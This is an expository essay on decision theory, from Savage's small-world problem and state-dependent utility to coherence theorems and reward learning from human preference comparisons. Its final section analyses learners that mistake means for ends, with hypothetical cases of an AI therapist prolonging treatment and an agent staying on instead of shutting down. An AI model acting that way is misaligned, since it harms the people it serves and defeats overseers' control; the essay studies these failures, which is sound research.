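Suppose an umbrella is worth 8 to the traveller in rain and 1 in dry weather, and having no umbrella is worth 0. The probability of rain is 0.5, so she gives "has an umbrella" its average value of 4.5. Someone offers her a ticket that will get her an umbrella only if it rains. She multiplies 4.5 by the chance of rain and values the ticket at 2.25. But she would get the umbrella only when it is worth 8, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. If she can have a prize worth 3 in any weather instead, she will take the prize and be worse off by 1 on average.

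Savage worked out when a small world is free of this error. For any two of its consequences f and g, and any event B with a positive probability, it must be true that

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g),

where E stands for expected utility in the grand world. Learning that B has happened must not change how much better f is than g on average. The umbrella is better than nothing by 8 if it rains but by 4.5 overall, so the condition fails. It would hold if a draw from a drum of numbered tickets decided who got the umbrella, because the draw reveals nothing about the weather. With 60 winning tickets out of 100, a chance in the draw is worth 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7, and this is correct.

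Some failures of this kind violate Savage's postulates, the conditions he places on a person's preferences. One of them requires that the prize not affect which of two events she would rather bet on. If the prize is an umbrella, she would rather bet on rain than on the draw, because the bet on rain is worth 4 and the bet on the draw is worth 2.7. If the prize is worth 3 in any weather, she would rather bet on the draw, because the bet on rain is worth 1.5 and the bet on the draw is worth 1.8. Her preferences therefore violate the postulate.

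Now suppose that the only prizes are the umbrella and a cape that is worth half as much in either kind of weather, 4 in rain and 0.5 when it's dry. Every prize then favours rain in the same proportion, and her preferences can satisfy all the postulates. Savage shows how to derive a probability from them:

Q(B) = P(B) · E(f − g | B) / E(f − g),

where P is her probability in the grand world. For rain, this gives 0.5 × 8/4.5 = 8/9, although she thinks that rain and dry weather are equally likely.

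Savage called a small world like this a pseudo-microcosm and found, somewhat to his surprise, that its utilities are still correct. If the traveller multiplies 4.5 by 8/9, she gets 4, the right value for the ticket. She goes wrong only if she takes the probability from elsewhere, such as the 0.5 from a weather forecast. Both numbers are correct, but multiplying them does not give the value of the ticket.

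Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he had no practical test for one. Two prizes that differ in value by the same amount in every state would be enough for a test, such as getting nothing and getting the prize worth 3 in this example. But she must already know something about the grand world to know that the difference is constant.

### Prizes that must work in every state

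Savage finds out which of two events someone thinks more likely by asking which she would rather bet on. Her answer reveals her beliefs only if the prize is worth the same to her whichever event occurs. He therefore also requires that if she prefers one consequence to another, she still prefers it given any event she considers possible. The traveller prefers the umbrella to the prize worth 3, but not if she knows the weather will be dry, so her preferences break this rule too.

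Savage also needs to compare consequences using only preferences between acts, so he uses constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that his derivation of utilities assumes a constant act for every consequence, though he does not state this as a postulate. In the omelet example, one such act would produce a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg was rotten.

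These two requirements conflict, because describing a consequence more fully helps keep its value the same in every state but makes it harder to obtain in every state. Gaifman and Liu discuss another of Savage's examples, in which someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. She could own either one wherever the picnic takes place, but which is better depends on whether there is water nearby. Savage therefore describes the consequences more fully, for example as a refreshing swim with friends. The swim may have the same value in every state, but a constant act would then have to provide it even where there is no water.

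Gaifman and Liu show that two constant acts are enough for problems with finitely many events, acts and consequences, provided that one is better than the other. As with vanilla ice cream, an act that ranks between them is exactly as good as some gamble between the two, and its utility is the gamble's chance of giving the better one. If the two constant acts have values of 10 and 0, the umbrella ticket has a utility of 0.4. This method does not require anyone to imagine an umbrella in the rain on a dry day, but it still relies on two acts whose values do not change from state to state, and someone's preferences cannot prove that any act has this property.

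### A man whose wife may die

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to Leonard Savage's theory in a 1971 letter to him (Aumann, 1987). *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops Aumann's case in detail. In it, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances. A decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets.

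Suppose Smith thinks that she is equally likely to live or die. If she lives, £x will have a utility of x for him. If she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much, so £x will have a utility of x/2. A bet that pays £100 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, and one that pays £100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and the theorist concludes that he gives her a 2/3 chance of survival. This is the same mistake as inferring from the umbrella bets that rain has a probability of 8/9.

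Baccelli describes three other ways Smith might react to her death. In one, money would mean nothing to him, so he would never bet on her death, and the theorist would conclude that he was certain she would live. In another, he would give up worldly things and want less money, so he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

In the remaining case, he would become more cautious, and £x would have a utility of √x if she died. One bet pays if she dies. A second pays only if she lives and he draws the one winning ball out of five, which together have a probability of 0.1. If the prize is £100, the first bet has an expected utility of 5 and the second 10, so he seems to think her death is the less likely event. If the prize is £9, the first has an expected utility of 1.5 and the second 0.9, so he seems to think her death is more likely. The first two reactions, in which he enjoys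 money less or not at all, are harder to detect because they violate none of the postulates.

Savage replied that the consequences should be "£100 and she has survived" and "£100 and she has died", rather than just "£100". This common remedy, describing outcomes more fully, makes their values independent of the state. But Baccelli notes that it creates endless impossible acts, including one that results in "£100 and she has survived" when the operation has killed her. It also rules out by definition any utility that depends on the state, although economists who study insurance often assume, for example, that the value of money depends on a person's health.

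### What bets leave open

In *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021), a short calculation shows how little Smith's bets reveal about his beliefs. If p is the probability of a state, u is the utility of a consequence, and q is any other positive probability, then

p · u = q · (p/q) · u.

So we can replace p with q if we multiply the utilities in that state by p/q. The first row of the table below describes Smith as he is, but the other rows fit his preferences equally well.

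| Probability that she lives | Probability that she dies | Utility of £x if she lives | Utility of £x if she dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | x | x/2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 3x/4 | 3x/4 |
| 9/10 | 1/10 | 5x/9 | 5x/2 |

In every row, a pound Smith receives if she lives adds 0.5 to his expected utility, and a pound he receives if she dies adds 0.25. Savage's theorem yields a unique probability only because Savage chooses the row in which utility does not depend on the state. That choice is convenient, but Smith's preferences do not show that this row is the true one. One could even represent everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates as having the same beliefs.

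We can still tell from Smith's preferences how he ranks sums of money after the operation and how much risk he would then accept, because multiplying all the utilities in one state by the same positive number changes no choice between gambles within that state. But we can't tell how much a pound in one state matters to him compared with a pound in the other, and without that comparison we can't work out his probabilities.

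Some later theories accept this and assign one number to each combination of a state and a consequence, without dividing it into a probability and a utility. Baccelli notes that these numbers are enough to predict much of what interests economists. Mrs Smith wants to know her chances, which she could not work out from these numbers.

In *Moral expectation with moral hazard*, Drèze tries to get the missing comparison from people's influence on events. His theory allows someone to choose an act together with an unobserved strategy that may affect which event occurs. Suppose an archer bets on whether he will hit a target. He can miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to what he thinks of his skill. But if we could find the reward for missing that makes him indifferent between hitting and missing, we would know that the two results had the same utility for him. Two such points would put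 his utilities for money in both states on the same scale. The method does not help with Smith, who can't affect the operation. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues that even people who can influence the events they bet on may behave as Savage's theory describes, so it may also be unclear whether someone is in the archer's position.

In the 1980s, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind used hypothetical preferences instead. Suppose we ask Smith to imagine that she has an even chance of living or dying, and that he will have £1,000 either way. We have given him the probabilities, so his own opinion of the operation does not matter. He says he would give up £50 if she lives for anything more than £100 if she dies. A pound therefore has twice as much utility for him if she lives. His actual bets also give a pound twice as much weight if she lives.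 Utility explains that whole difference, so he must think her equally likely to live or die.

Baccelli explains that this method works only if Smith's hypothetical and actual preferences agree about gambles within each state. If money would mean nothing to Smith after her death, we can learn from his hypothetical answers that this is why he never bets on her death, but not how probable he thinks it is. The method also needs comparisons between lotteries with different chances of her survival. Nobody can let Smith choose between a 90 per cent chance and a 40 per cent chance, so his choices cannot reveal these preferences. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem must use preferences that go beyond choices.

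### Jeffrey's desirability

In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory that does not divide the world into states and consequences. It assigns a desirability to any proposition, such as "I have an umbrella" or "it rains and I have an umbrella". If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the different ways in which a proposition X could be true, then

des(X) = Σ P(Yᵢ | X) · des(X and Yᵢ).

The desirability of "I have an umbrella" is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, as before. The desirability of holding the ticket is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4, because she gets an umbrella if it rains and no umbrella if it is dry. The formula does not use 4.5 to value the ticket, because if she has an umbrella through the ticket, the probability of rain is 1 and the umbrella is worth 8.

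It also doesn't matter where the analysis stops. Suppose the 8 is itself an average. In rain without wind, which makes up three quarters of rainy days, the umbrella is worth 10. On the other rainy days, the wind soon breaks it and it is worth only 2. We can calculate the desirability of having an umbrella directly from the finer cases:

0.375 × 10 + 0.125 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

The result is the same because the probability of rain multiplied by the probability of wind given rain is the probability of both. We could also divide the windy days by how far she has to walk. At every level, the desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the finer propositions it divides into, so no level has to count as the level of outcomes, and the theory needs no constant acts.

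The drawback is that each desirability depends on what the agent believes. Suppose a hotel usually puts umbrellas in its rooms when the forecast is bad, so that finding one raises the traveller's probability of rain to 0.9. The desirability of "I have an umbrella" is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which beliefs lower the desirability instead. Someone who wants a large flat may not be glad to learn that she will live in one, because its size suggests a high rent or a poor location. The textbook distinguishes this desirability from the flat's "subvalue" for size, which holds the rent and location fixed and does not depend on her beliefs.

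An umbrella has a desirability of 4.5 if it comes from the drum, 8 if it comes from the ticket, and 7.3 if it comes from the hotel. The traveller can reuse the 4.5 wherever how she gets the umbrella gives her no evidence about the weather, as Savage's condition requires.

### Joyce on small worlds

Desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, which can be a poor guide to action. Suppose the traveller tends to take her umbrella on mornings before rain, without knowing why. Given that she takes it, the probability of rain is 0.9, so taking it has a desirability of 7.3, but taking it doesn't cause rain. If the probability of rain is 0.5 whatever she does, she would do better on average to take a book that is worth 5 in any weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theory uses probabilities that depend on what an option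 causes, rather than on what it is evidence for.

Treating an intermediate state as an outcome can make the level of description matter again. If the traveller treats "I have my umbrella" as the outcome and gives it its desirability of 7.3, no causal probability will correct the error, because the 7.3 already includes the evidence about the weather. She has to use outcomes such as "I have my umbrella in the rain". The philosopher David Lewis called a division into states "rich" if it meets a condition of this kind. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that the outcomes must be described so fully that learning how results depend on the agent's acts would not change their value.

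James Joyce's theory avoids this requirement by averaging the value of each coarse outcome under the supposition that the agent performs the act being evaluated. If the traveller takes her umbrella, rain still has a probability of 0.5, so having the umbrella is worth 4.5. If she accepts the ticket and gets an umbrella, it is certainly raining, so having the umbrella is worth 8. This makes an act's value the same however finely she describes its outcomes, but an intermediate state may need a different value for each act that leads to it.

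In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce proves a theorem that covers both Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory. Preferences alone do not determine unique probabilities in Jeffrey's theory, so Joyce obtains them by also using the agent's judgments about which of two propositions is more likely. Like the defenders of hypothetical preferences, he relies on more than choices.

He responds to the small-world problem by treating the values in a coarse analysis as the agent's best estimates of the values a finer one would give. She can reasonably act on them if she expects that more detail would not change her decision. This is less demanding than Savage's condition, because she does not have to complete the finer analysis. By her present beliefs, the estimates are also right on average. For example, if the traveller values having an umbrella in the rain at 8, she doesn't expect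 that taking the wind into account would, on average, raise or lower that value.

That guarantee covers only the possibilities to which she has already given a probability. If she has forgotten that the stadium bans umbrellas, her estimates can be consistent but far too high. She may also have no finished grand-world analysis to estimate, because people often form their probabilities and preferences only when they start to analyse a particular decision. *Making decisions in large worlds* argues that for such reasons we must look beyond Bayesian decision theory, which tells people to maximize expected utility using their own probabilities.

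Joyce's response also assumes that values are ordinary averages. Lara Buchak's more recent theory, risk-weighted expected utility, lets a cautious agent give less weight to the chance of a better result, for example by squaring its probability. Suppose such an agent has a 0.75 chance of £100 and assigns £x a utility of x. She values the gamble at 0.75² × 100 = 56.25. But she can also describe it as a coin toss that pays £100 on heads and leads, on tails, to a second toss with a 0.5 chance of £100. If she treats the second toss as an outcome, its value is 0.5² × 100 = 25, and the value of the whole gamble is 25 + 0.5² × 75 = 43.75. The chances and prizes are the same in both descriptions, so such an agent must decide which states to treat as outcomes before she can value the gamble.

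## What choices between intermediate states reveal

Someone who chooses a train ticket over cash shows that, at that moment, she expects more from the ticket, but not why. She may want to reach the coast, be bound for an airport on the same line, or wrongly believe that she can sell the ticket for twice its price.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an AI assistant that learns what its user, Alice, likes by watching what she chooses. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The assistant could not tell which is true even if it saw her make the same choice every evening.

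An observer can still learn something from an agent's choices before he has any theory of her ends, because the values of states that serve the same ends must be consistent with one another.

### Values that fit together

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth illustrates this with a number game in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). A player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player can add 2, subtract 1, double the number if it is divisible by 5, or apply a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that is not allowed leaves the number unchanged. Utility depends only on the last number. From 23, the player can move to 25, 22 or 70, or stay at 23.

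By Bellman's equation, the value of 23 with five turns left must equal the highest of the values of 23, 25, 22 and 70 with four turns left, whatever the final numbers are worth. Suppose the player has stored values of 3, 8, 5 and 6 for those four numbers, and 11 for 23 with five turns left. The highest of the four is 8, so at least one entry is wrong. An observer can tell this without knowing which numbers the player wants, but he has to know the rules. If the player could also turn 23 into 40, and 40 had a value of 11 with four turns left, the same entries would be consistent.

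Wentworth concludes that a system whose stored values break Bellman's equation does not maximize any utility over final states. This is slightly too strong, because the player only compares states with the same number of turns left. If he doubled the value of every state with five turns left and changed nothing else, the equation would fail, but he would still make the best moves. His moves are therefore better evidence than his stored values of whether he maximizes a utility over final states.

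### Cookies, carrots and pizza

Wentworth's next example uses only the moves. At time 1, a system that has a cookie always exchanges it for a carrot, although it could keep the cookie. If it has a carrot, it always exchanges it for a pizza, and if it has a pizza, it always exchanges it for a cookie. Suppose that it would choose at random between equally good options. Its choices then require the values at time 2 to satisfy

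V₂(carrot) > V₂(cookie), V₂(pizza) > V₂(carrot) and V₂(cookie) > V₂(pizza).

Together, these inequalities would make the cookie better than itself, so no values fit the policy. If the system can break ties arbitrarily, each > becomes ≥, and the three snacks must have equal value. Other snacks can still have different values. An apple, for example, can be worth less if the system never trades one of the three for it.

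*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) generalizes this. Suppose a policy chooses state C over D in one situation and, at the same stage, D over C in another. If the policy is optimal, C and D must have the same value, so the final states it reaches from them must be equally good. These equalities can form chains. The paper proves that if such chains connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a utility that makes them all equally good. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some utility that makes some final states better than others. The first case includes a policy of always staying put in an environment where every state is one step from every other, since each state would have to be at least as good as the rest.

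The theorem holds even if no one exploits the system's choices, and a version of it holds for systems that are only roughly optimal. Suppose each exchange of snacks can fall short of the best option by at most 0.1. Then the carrot is worth at most 0.1 less than the cookie, the pizza at most 0.1 less than the carrot, and the cookie at most 0.1 less than the pizza, so no two of the values can differ by more than 0.2.

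The proof assumes that the result of every action is certain and that the agent can see the whole state. Wentworth and Lorell think it would be easy to extend the proof to actions with random results, but the proof would fail if the agent were uncertain about the present state.

They also assume no rewards along the way. Without that assumption, an observer could explain any choice by a reward large enough to outweigh everything that comes later. In the number game, a reward of 3 for moving from 23 to 25 would make the stored value of 11 correct.

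Finally, different routes must be able to lead to the same state. In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Steve Byrnes points out that if the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes ever meet, any policy is optimal for a utility that favours the final state that policy reaches. Another reader imagines an agent that goes to prize room A when it enters by the front door and to prize room B when it enters by the side door. If both doors lead to the same hall and only the prizes count, the prizes must be equally good. If being in the hall counts as a different state depending on which door the agent used, the agent may just prefer to walk straight on.

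### Paying to be hungry again

The usual argument against circular preferences is that they cost money. In Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), someone prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to receive a slice with mushrooms and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then switches for free from pineapple to onions, and from onions back to mushrooms. He ends up with the slice he started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because keeping the first slice and the penny would have been better.

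A hungry diner pays for a good meal and enjoys it. Once she is full, she would happily pay to be hungry again so that she could enjoy another. She also pays to return to the state she started in, but it is hard to see what she is doing wrong.

The pizza buyer never eats between exchanges, whereas the diner enjoys a meal on every round. Suppose a meal gives the diner 5 units of utility in pleasure and costs her 1, becoming hungry again costs her 2, and eating and becoming hungry take one step each. With one step left, being hungry is worth 4 because she can still eat, and being full is worth 0. With two steps left, being hungry is worth 4 and being full is worth 2, because she can pay to become hungry and then eat. With three steps left, the values are 6 and 2. As long as there is time for a meal, being hungry is worth more than being full, and she gives it up only for the pleasure of eating.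 Her decision to eat doesn't show that she ranks being full above being hungry, so her ranking of the two states has no cycle.

We can test this explanation by closing the kitchen. The diner should then refuse to pay to become hungry. If she paid anyway, and then paid for a pill that removed the hunger without giving her any pleasure, she would be in the same position as the pizza buyer.

The cycle also disappears if the states are described more finely. "Full after one meal" differs from "full after two", so the diner never returns to the same state. But this would remove the pizza buyer's cycle too, since he goes from "mushrooms" to "mushrooms after three exchanges". As *a confusion about preference orderings* points out, the argument from lost money assumes states coarse enough that past trades don't affect what the person now prefers. *Money pumping* distinguishes strong money pumps from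 weak ones. In a strong money pump, the person returns to exactly the same situation, so someone can repeat the trades until the person's money runs out. In a weak one, the person only ends up where they would have been without trading, and lotteries they held along the way may have paid out.

Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that cyclic preferences are defective even if nobody exploits them, because they leave a person unable to make a choice that satisfies him. This suggests another test, which is to offer all the options at once. The diner, offered a choice of whole evenings, will pick the one with the best balance of meals and costs and won't want to change. But if we offer the pizza buyer all three slices, he will prefer one of the others whichever he picks.

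### Final states or whole histories

The diner illustrates a dilemma about what utility should apply to. A utility function defined only over whether she is hungry or full at the end of the evening cannot represent her choices, even though she makes no mistake. A function defined over whole histories can represent them, but any system, even a rock, then counts as optimal under a function that assigns 1 to the history the system actually produces and 0 to every other history.

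Wentworth and Lorell reply that coherence was always about whether a utility function over particular things fits a system's behaviour, not whether any utility function at all does. They choose final states because they are interested in agents that plan for distant results. Such an agent makes many choices long before anything it cares about happens, and those choices have to be consistent with one another.

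This gives the theorem content, but it also limits what the theorem can show. An agent that cares about the distant future must satisfy the condition if it plans well. The theorem does not show that a capable agent will care about the distant future, or that it will care about nothing else. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act honourably. If Bob turns down a profitable lie, he may be further from getting out of debt without having made a mistake.

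The boundary between final states and histories can also depend on the environment. Suppose a ledger that nobody can alter records every lie Bob tells. Each final state then includes a complete record of his lies, so his wish never to lie becomes a preference about final states. Byrnes would still describe it as a preference about how Bob acts, with the ledger as a device for implementing it. That seems right, because Bob would still wish never to lie if nobody kept a ledger.

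### Preferences with gaps

Wentworth and Lorell treat two options as equally good if the agent sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to the wider claim that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk a dominated strategy. Expected utility theory requires preferences to be complete, which means that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Thornley describes a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the chooser were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If the extra dollar makes no difference, she has a gap in her preferences, and they can't be represented by giving each option a single number.

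Such a gap seems to expose her to a loss. Call the egg with a dollar A, the egg alone A⁻, and the album B. Suppose she can take A, or decline it and then choose between B and A⁻. She does not prefer A to B, so she may decline A. She does not prefer B to A⁻, so she may then take A⁻, leaving her with a dollar less than if she had taken A.

Thornley's solution is for an agent never to choose anything worse than an option she has turned down. After declining A, she takes B instead of A⁻, and she does not prefer A⁻ to B. He proves that this policy never forces her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the options.

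The proof does not cover the pizza buyer, because his preferences are not transitive. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) construct a sequence of offers in which an agent with cyclic preferences like his loses money even though she knows all the offers in advance. Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* examines whether such arguments can support all the conditions of expected utility theory. Thornley notes that the book's arguments for conditions other than completeness assume complete preferences, so an agent with gaps in her preferences can resist those too.

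Wentworth and Lorell answer theories of this sort by saying that coherence is about revealed preferences. The theorem applies to an agent's choices, whatever else the agent has. The owner of the album sometimes takes A over B and sometimes B over A. If nobody has offered her A, she may take A⁻ over B, but after declining A she always takes B. If the states record only what is now on offer, the theorem implies that A, A⁻ and B are equally good for her, even though she never ends up with A⁻ when she could have had A.

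Both sides are right about the album's owner. Her policy is optimal only under a utility that treats all three prizes as equal, yet she loses nothing by following it. She has to remember an offer that has lapsed. Frieda also needed her memory to keep Allais's preferences without loss, but she had to refuse a million dollars that she wanted at the time, whereas the album's owner never has to refuse anything she prefers.

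### Histories that reduce to a number for each step

Some restrictions on preferences over histories allow each state or step to be assigned a numerical value without requiring the agent to care only about the distant future. Two theorems specify these restrictions exactly. Both concern preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories and assume the usual conditions for expected utility, including completeness and the independence axiom.

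Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, consider three further conditions, each stronger than the one before. The first, memorylessness, requires the agent to rank possible futures the same way regardless of how it reached its present state. A walker who likes variety violates this condition if she wants to take the inland path home after walking out along the coast, but the coastal path after walking out inland.

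If preferences are memoryless, each step has a reward and a positive factor that multiplies the utility of everything later. An injury that would halve someone's enjoyment of all later evenings has a factor of ½. It does not change how she ranks the evenings, but it halves the differences in utility between them. A condition called additivity rules out such factors by requiring that the past affect neither the agent's ranking of futures nor how much the differences between them matter. Utility is then the sum of the rewards.

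The strongest condition, path-obliviousness, requires that only the first and last states matter. If every state can be reached from some common starting state, preferences satisfy this condition exactly when the utility of any history from s to s′ is

φ(s′) − φ(s),

where φ assigns one number to each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say that chess, tennis and freestyle swimming are like this, because only the final result matters. Gymnastics and diving are not, because judges score the performance. The diner also violates the condition. An evening on which she eats once and becomes hungry again begins and ends in the same state as an evening on which she does nothing, so it should be worth 0. With the numbers above, it is worth 5 − 1 − 2 = 2.

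Path-obliviousness gives each state s a number, φ(s), that is the same in every environment. This number is the value of ending in s, not the value of being in s and continuing. If a chess player cares only about winning, φ is the same for every unfinished position, whether or not she is a rook ahead. Her chance of winning from each position still depends on the rules and her opponent. The formula also resembles the reward-shaping bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged, but here the differences in φ between final states determine which policy is best.

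Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, allow rewards along the way. The hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is that we can think of all goals as the maximization of an expected sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues ask when there is a reward r(t) for each step t, and a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1, such that the utility of taking step t and then having history h is

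u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Neither r(t) nor γ(t) may depend on anything before or after the step. For an agent that satisfies the conditions for expected utility, the formula holds exactly when putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor γ(t) that depends only on that step. If the factor is 1, the agent doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories has the extra step. For example, suppose the factor is 1, a walk has a reward of −1, dinner is worth 10 and a sandwich is worth 4. An even chance of a walk followed by dinner, or a sandwich with no walk, is worth (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. An even chance of a walk followed by a sandwich, or dinner with no walk, is worth (3 + 10)/2, which is also 6.5.

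The walker who likes variety violates this condition, since no factor from 0 to 1 can reverse a preference. An agent that dislikes variation in its total reward can violate it too. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. Suppose each chance is a half, and the agent values a strategy at its average total minus three times the variance of the total. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the strategy is worth 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1, so the strategy is worth 1. Its best choice therefore depends on what it first received.

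Bowling and colleagues propose recording the first reward as part of the state. One can then find new rewards that make the same policy optimal, but they will not represent all the agent's preferences. For example, an even chance of a total of 0 or 2 has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so the agent values it at −2. The agent would therefore prefer either total for certain to this gamble, which violates the independence axiom.

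If a reward may depend on the whole history, expected utility is enough to guarantee that a reward exists, because the reward for each step can be the change in utility that the step brings. This brings back the difficulty that a utility over histories can fit any behaviour. Under the additional condition, r(t) describes the agent's ends and stays the same in every environment, because the preferences that determine it don't refer to any environment. The values of states still have to be worked out for each environment.

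### When a learner takes means for ends

Observers rarely see choices between lotteries over whole histories. A common way to train artificial agents is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which clip they prefer, and find rewards that explain the answers. The standard method assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. If one total exceeds the other by x, the method assumes that people choose that clip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so the choice is nearly even when the difference is small and nearly certain when it is large.

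People may also care about where a clip leads, so Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, added the value of the last state to the rewards before it. Marklund and colleagues then worked out what happens if people choose this way but the learner assumes they count only rewards.

Suppose that two clips start in the same state s₀ and last one step, with one leading to s and the other to s′. The difference between them for the person choosing is

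(r(s₀) + V(s)) − (r(s₀) + V(s′)) = V(s) − V(s′).

The learner attributes this difference to the rewards of s and s′, so with unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, its reward estimate equals the value function V plus a constant. At the traveller's counter, where the ticket was worth 0.7 and the cash 0.6, the learner would give the ticket a reward 0.1 higher than it gives the cash. An agent trained on these rewards would still prefer tickets during a rail strike.

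Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states, which we can call the common state, the means and the end, to show how badly this can go wrong. The states' true rewards are 0, −1 and M. The agent can move or stay when it is in the common state or at the means. Moving from the common state leads to the means with probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Moving from the means leads to the end, from which the agent always returns to the common state.

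Let ε be 0.05 and M be 20. An agent that always moves spends an average of 20 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 19 every 22 steps, or about 0.86 per step, which is the best possible average. Under this policy, the value of a state is how much more total reward the agent can expect if it starts there instead of in the common state:

| State | True reward | Value, and so learned reward |
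|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 17.3 |
| End | 20 | 19.1 |

Under the learned reward, a full round earns the agent 17.3 + 19.1 = 36.4 in 22 steps, or about 1.7 per step, while staying at the means earns it 17.3 per step. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore goes to the means and stays there for ever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.06 here.

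The agent can also get stuck when the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value function, with a weight of β on the value function. In this example, it gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.11. If M is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, a β of about 0.011 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above 0, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

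The learner's mistake is so harmful in this environment because the agent cannot return often to the high-reward state but can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value and low reward. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in other environments with these two features, but their theorem about small weights covers only this example. They also think learned rewards in practice are unlikely to be exact weighted averages of reward and value. With longer clips, the standard method would learn some mixture of the two instead of the value function alone.

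Marklund and colleagues find a similar pattern in 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. This resembles the three-state example, but the experiments were not designed to test it, and learned rewards can go wrong in other ways. In Private Eye, for instance, the agent sometimes jumped towards a suspect and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate error.

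Another imagined case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Good therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for longer and longer. A system that learned to value these short exercises for their own sake might repeat them indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming. Similarly, if people want an agent to shut down and it learns to value the steps towards shutting down, it may have a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

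### What people compare

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones. Suppose one clip shows someone taking two steps towards a station, another shows someone taking two steps away from it, and each step has a reward of −1. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split, whereas the regret model predicts that most people will prefer the first.

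Knox and colleagues found that regret explained people's choices better than total reward did. They also proved that a learner can identify exactly which policies are optimal from unlimited choices based on regret, if it interprets those choices correctly. This is not true in general for choices based on total reward.

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, it learns the optimal advantage of each action in each state, not the value function. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the three-state example, the advantage is 0 for moving, −0.86 for staying in the common state and −1.86 for staying at the means. An agent rewarded with these numbers always moves, which is the best policy.

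In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues study this mistake. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox's team noted that the mistake preserves the optimal policies if the learned advantages are exact, but found that when the advantages were only approximate, agents did poorly in a set of tasks that end. One possible reason is that an agent that does everything right earns a total of 0. Without discounting, an error of +0.01 on a step it can repeat would be enough to keep it from ever finishing.

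The same choices can support both the value function and the advantages, even though the two lead to opposite behaviour. If two clips start in the same state and each action has only one possible result, "reward plus future value" and "least regret" predict the same choices, because they differ only by the value of the starting state. For someone at the means, both predict a preference of 1.86 for moving over staying. A learner that assigns numbers to states may record this preference as 19.1 for the end and 17.3 for the means, and an agent trained on those numbers gets stuck. A learner that assigns numbers to actions may record it as 0 for moving and −1.86 for staying, and an agent trained on those numbers moves on.

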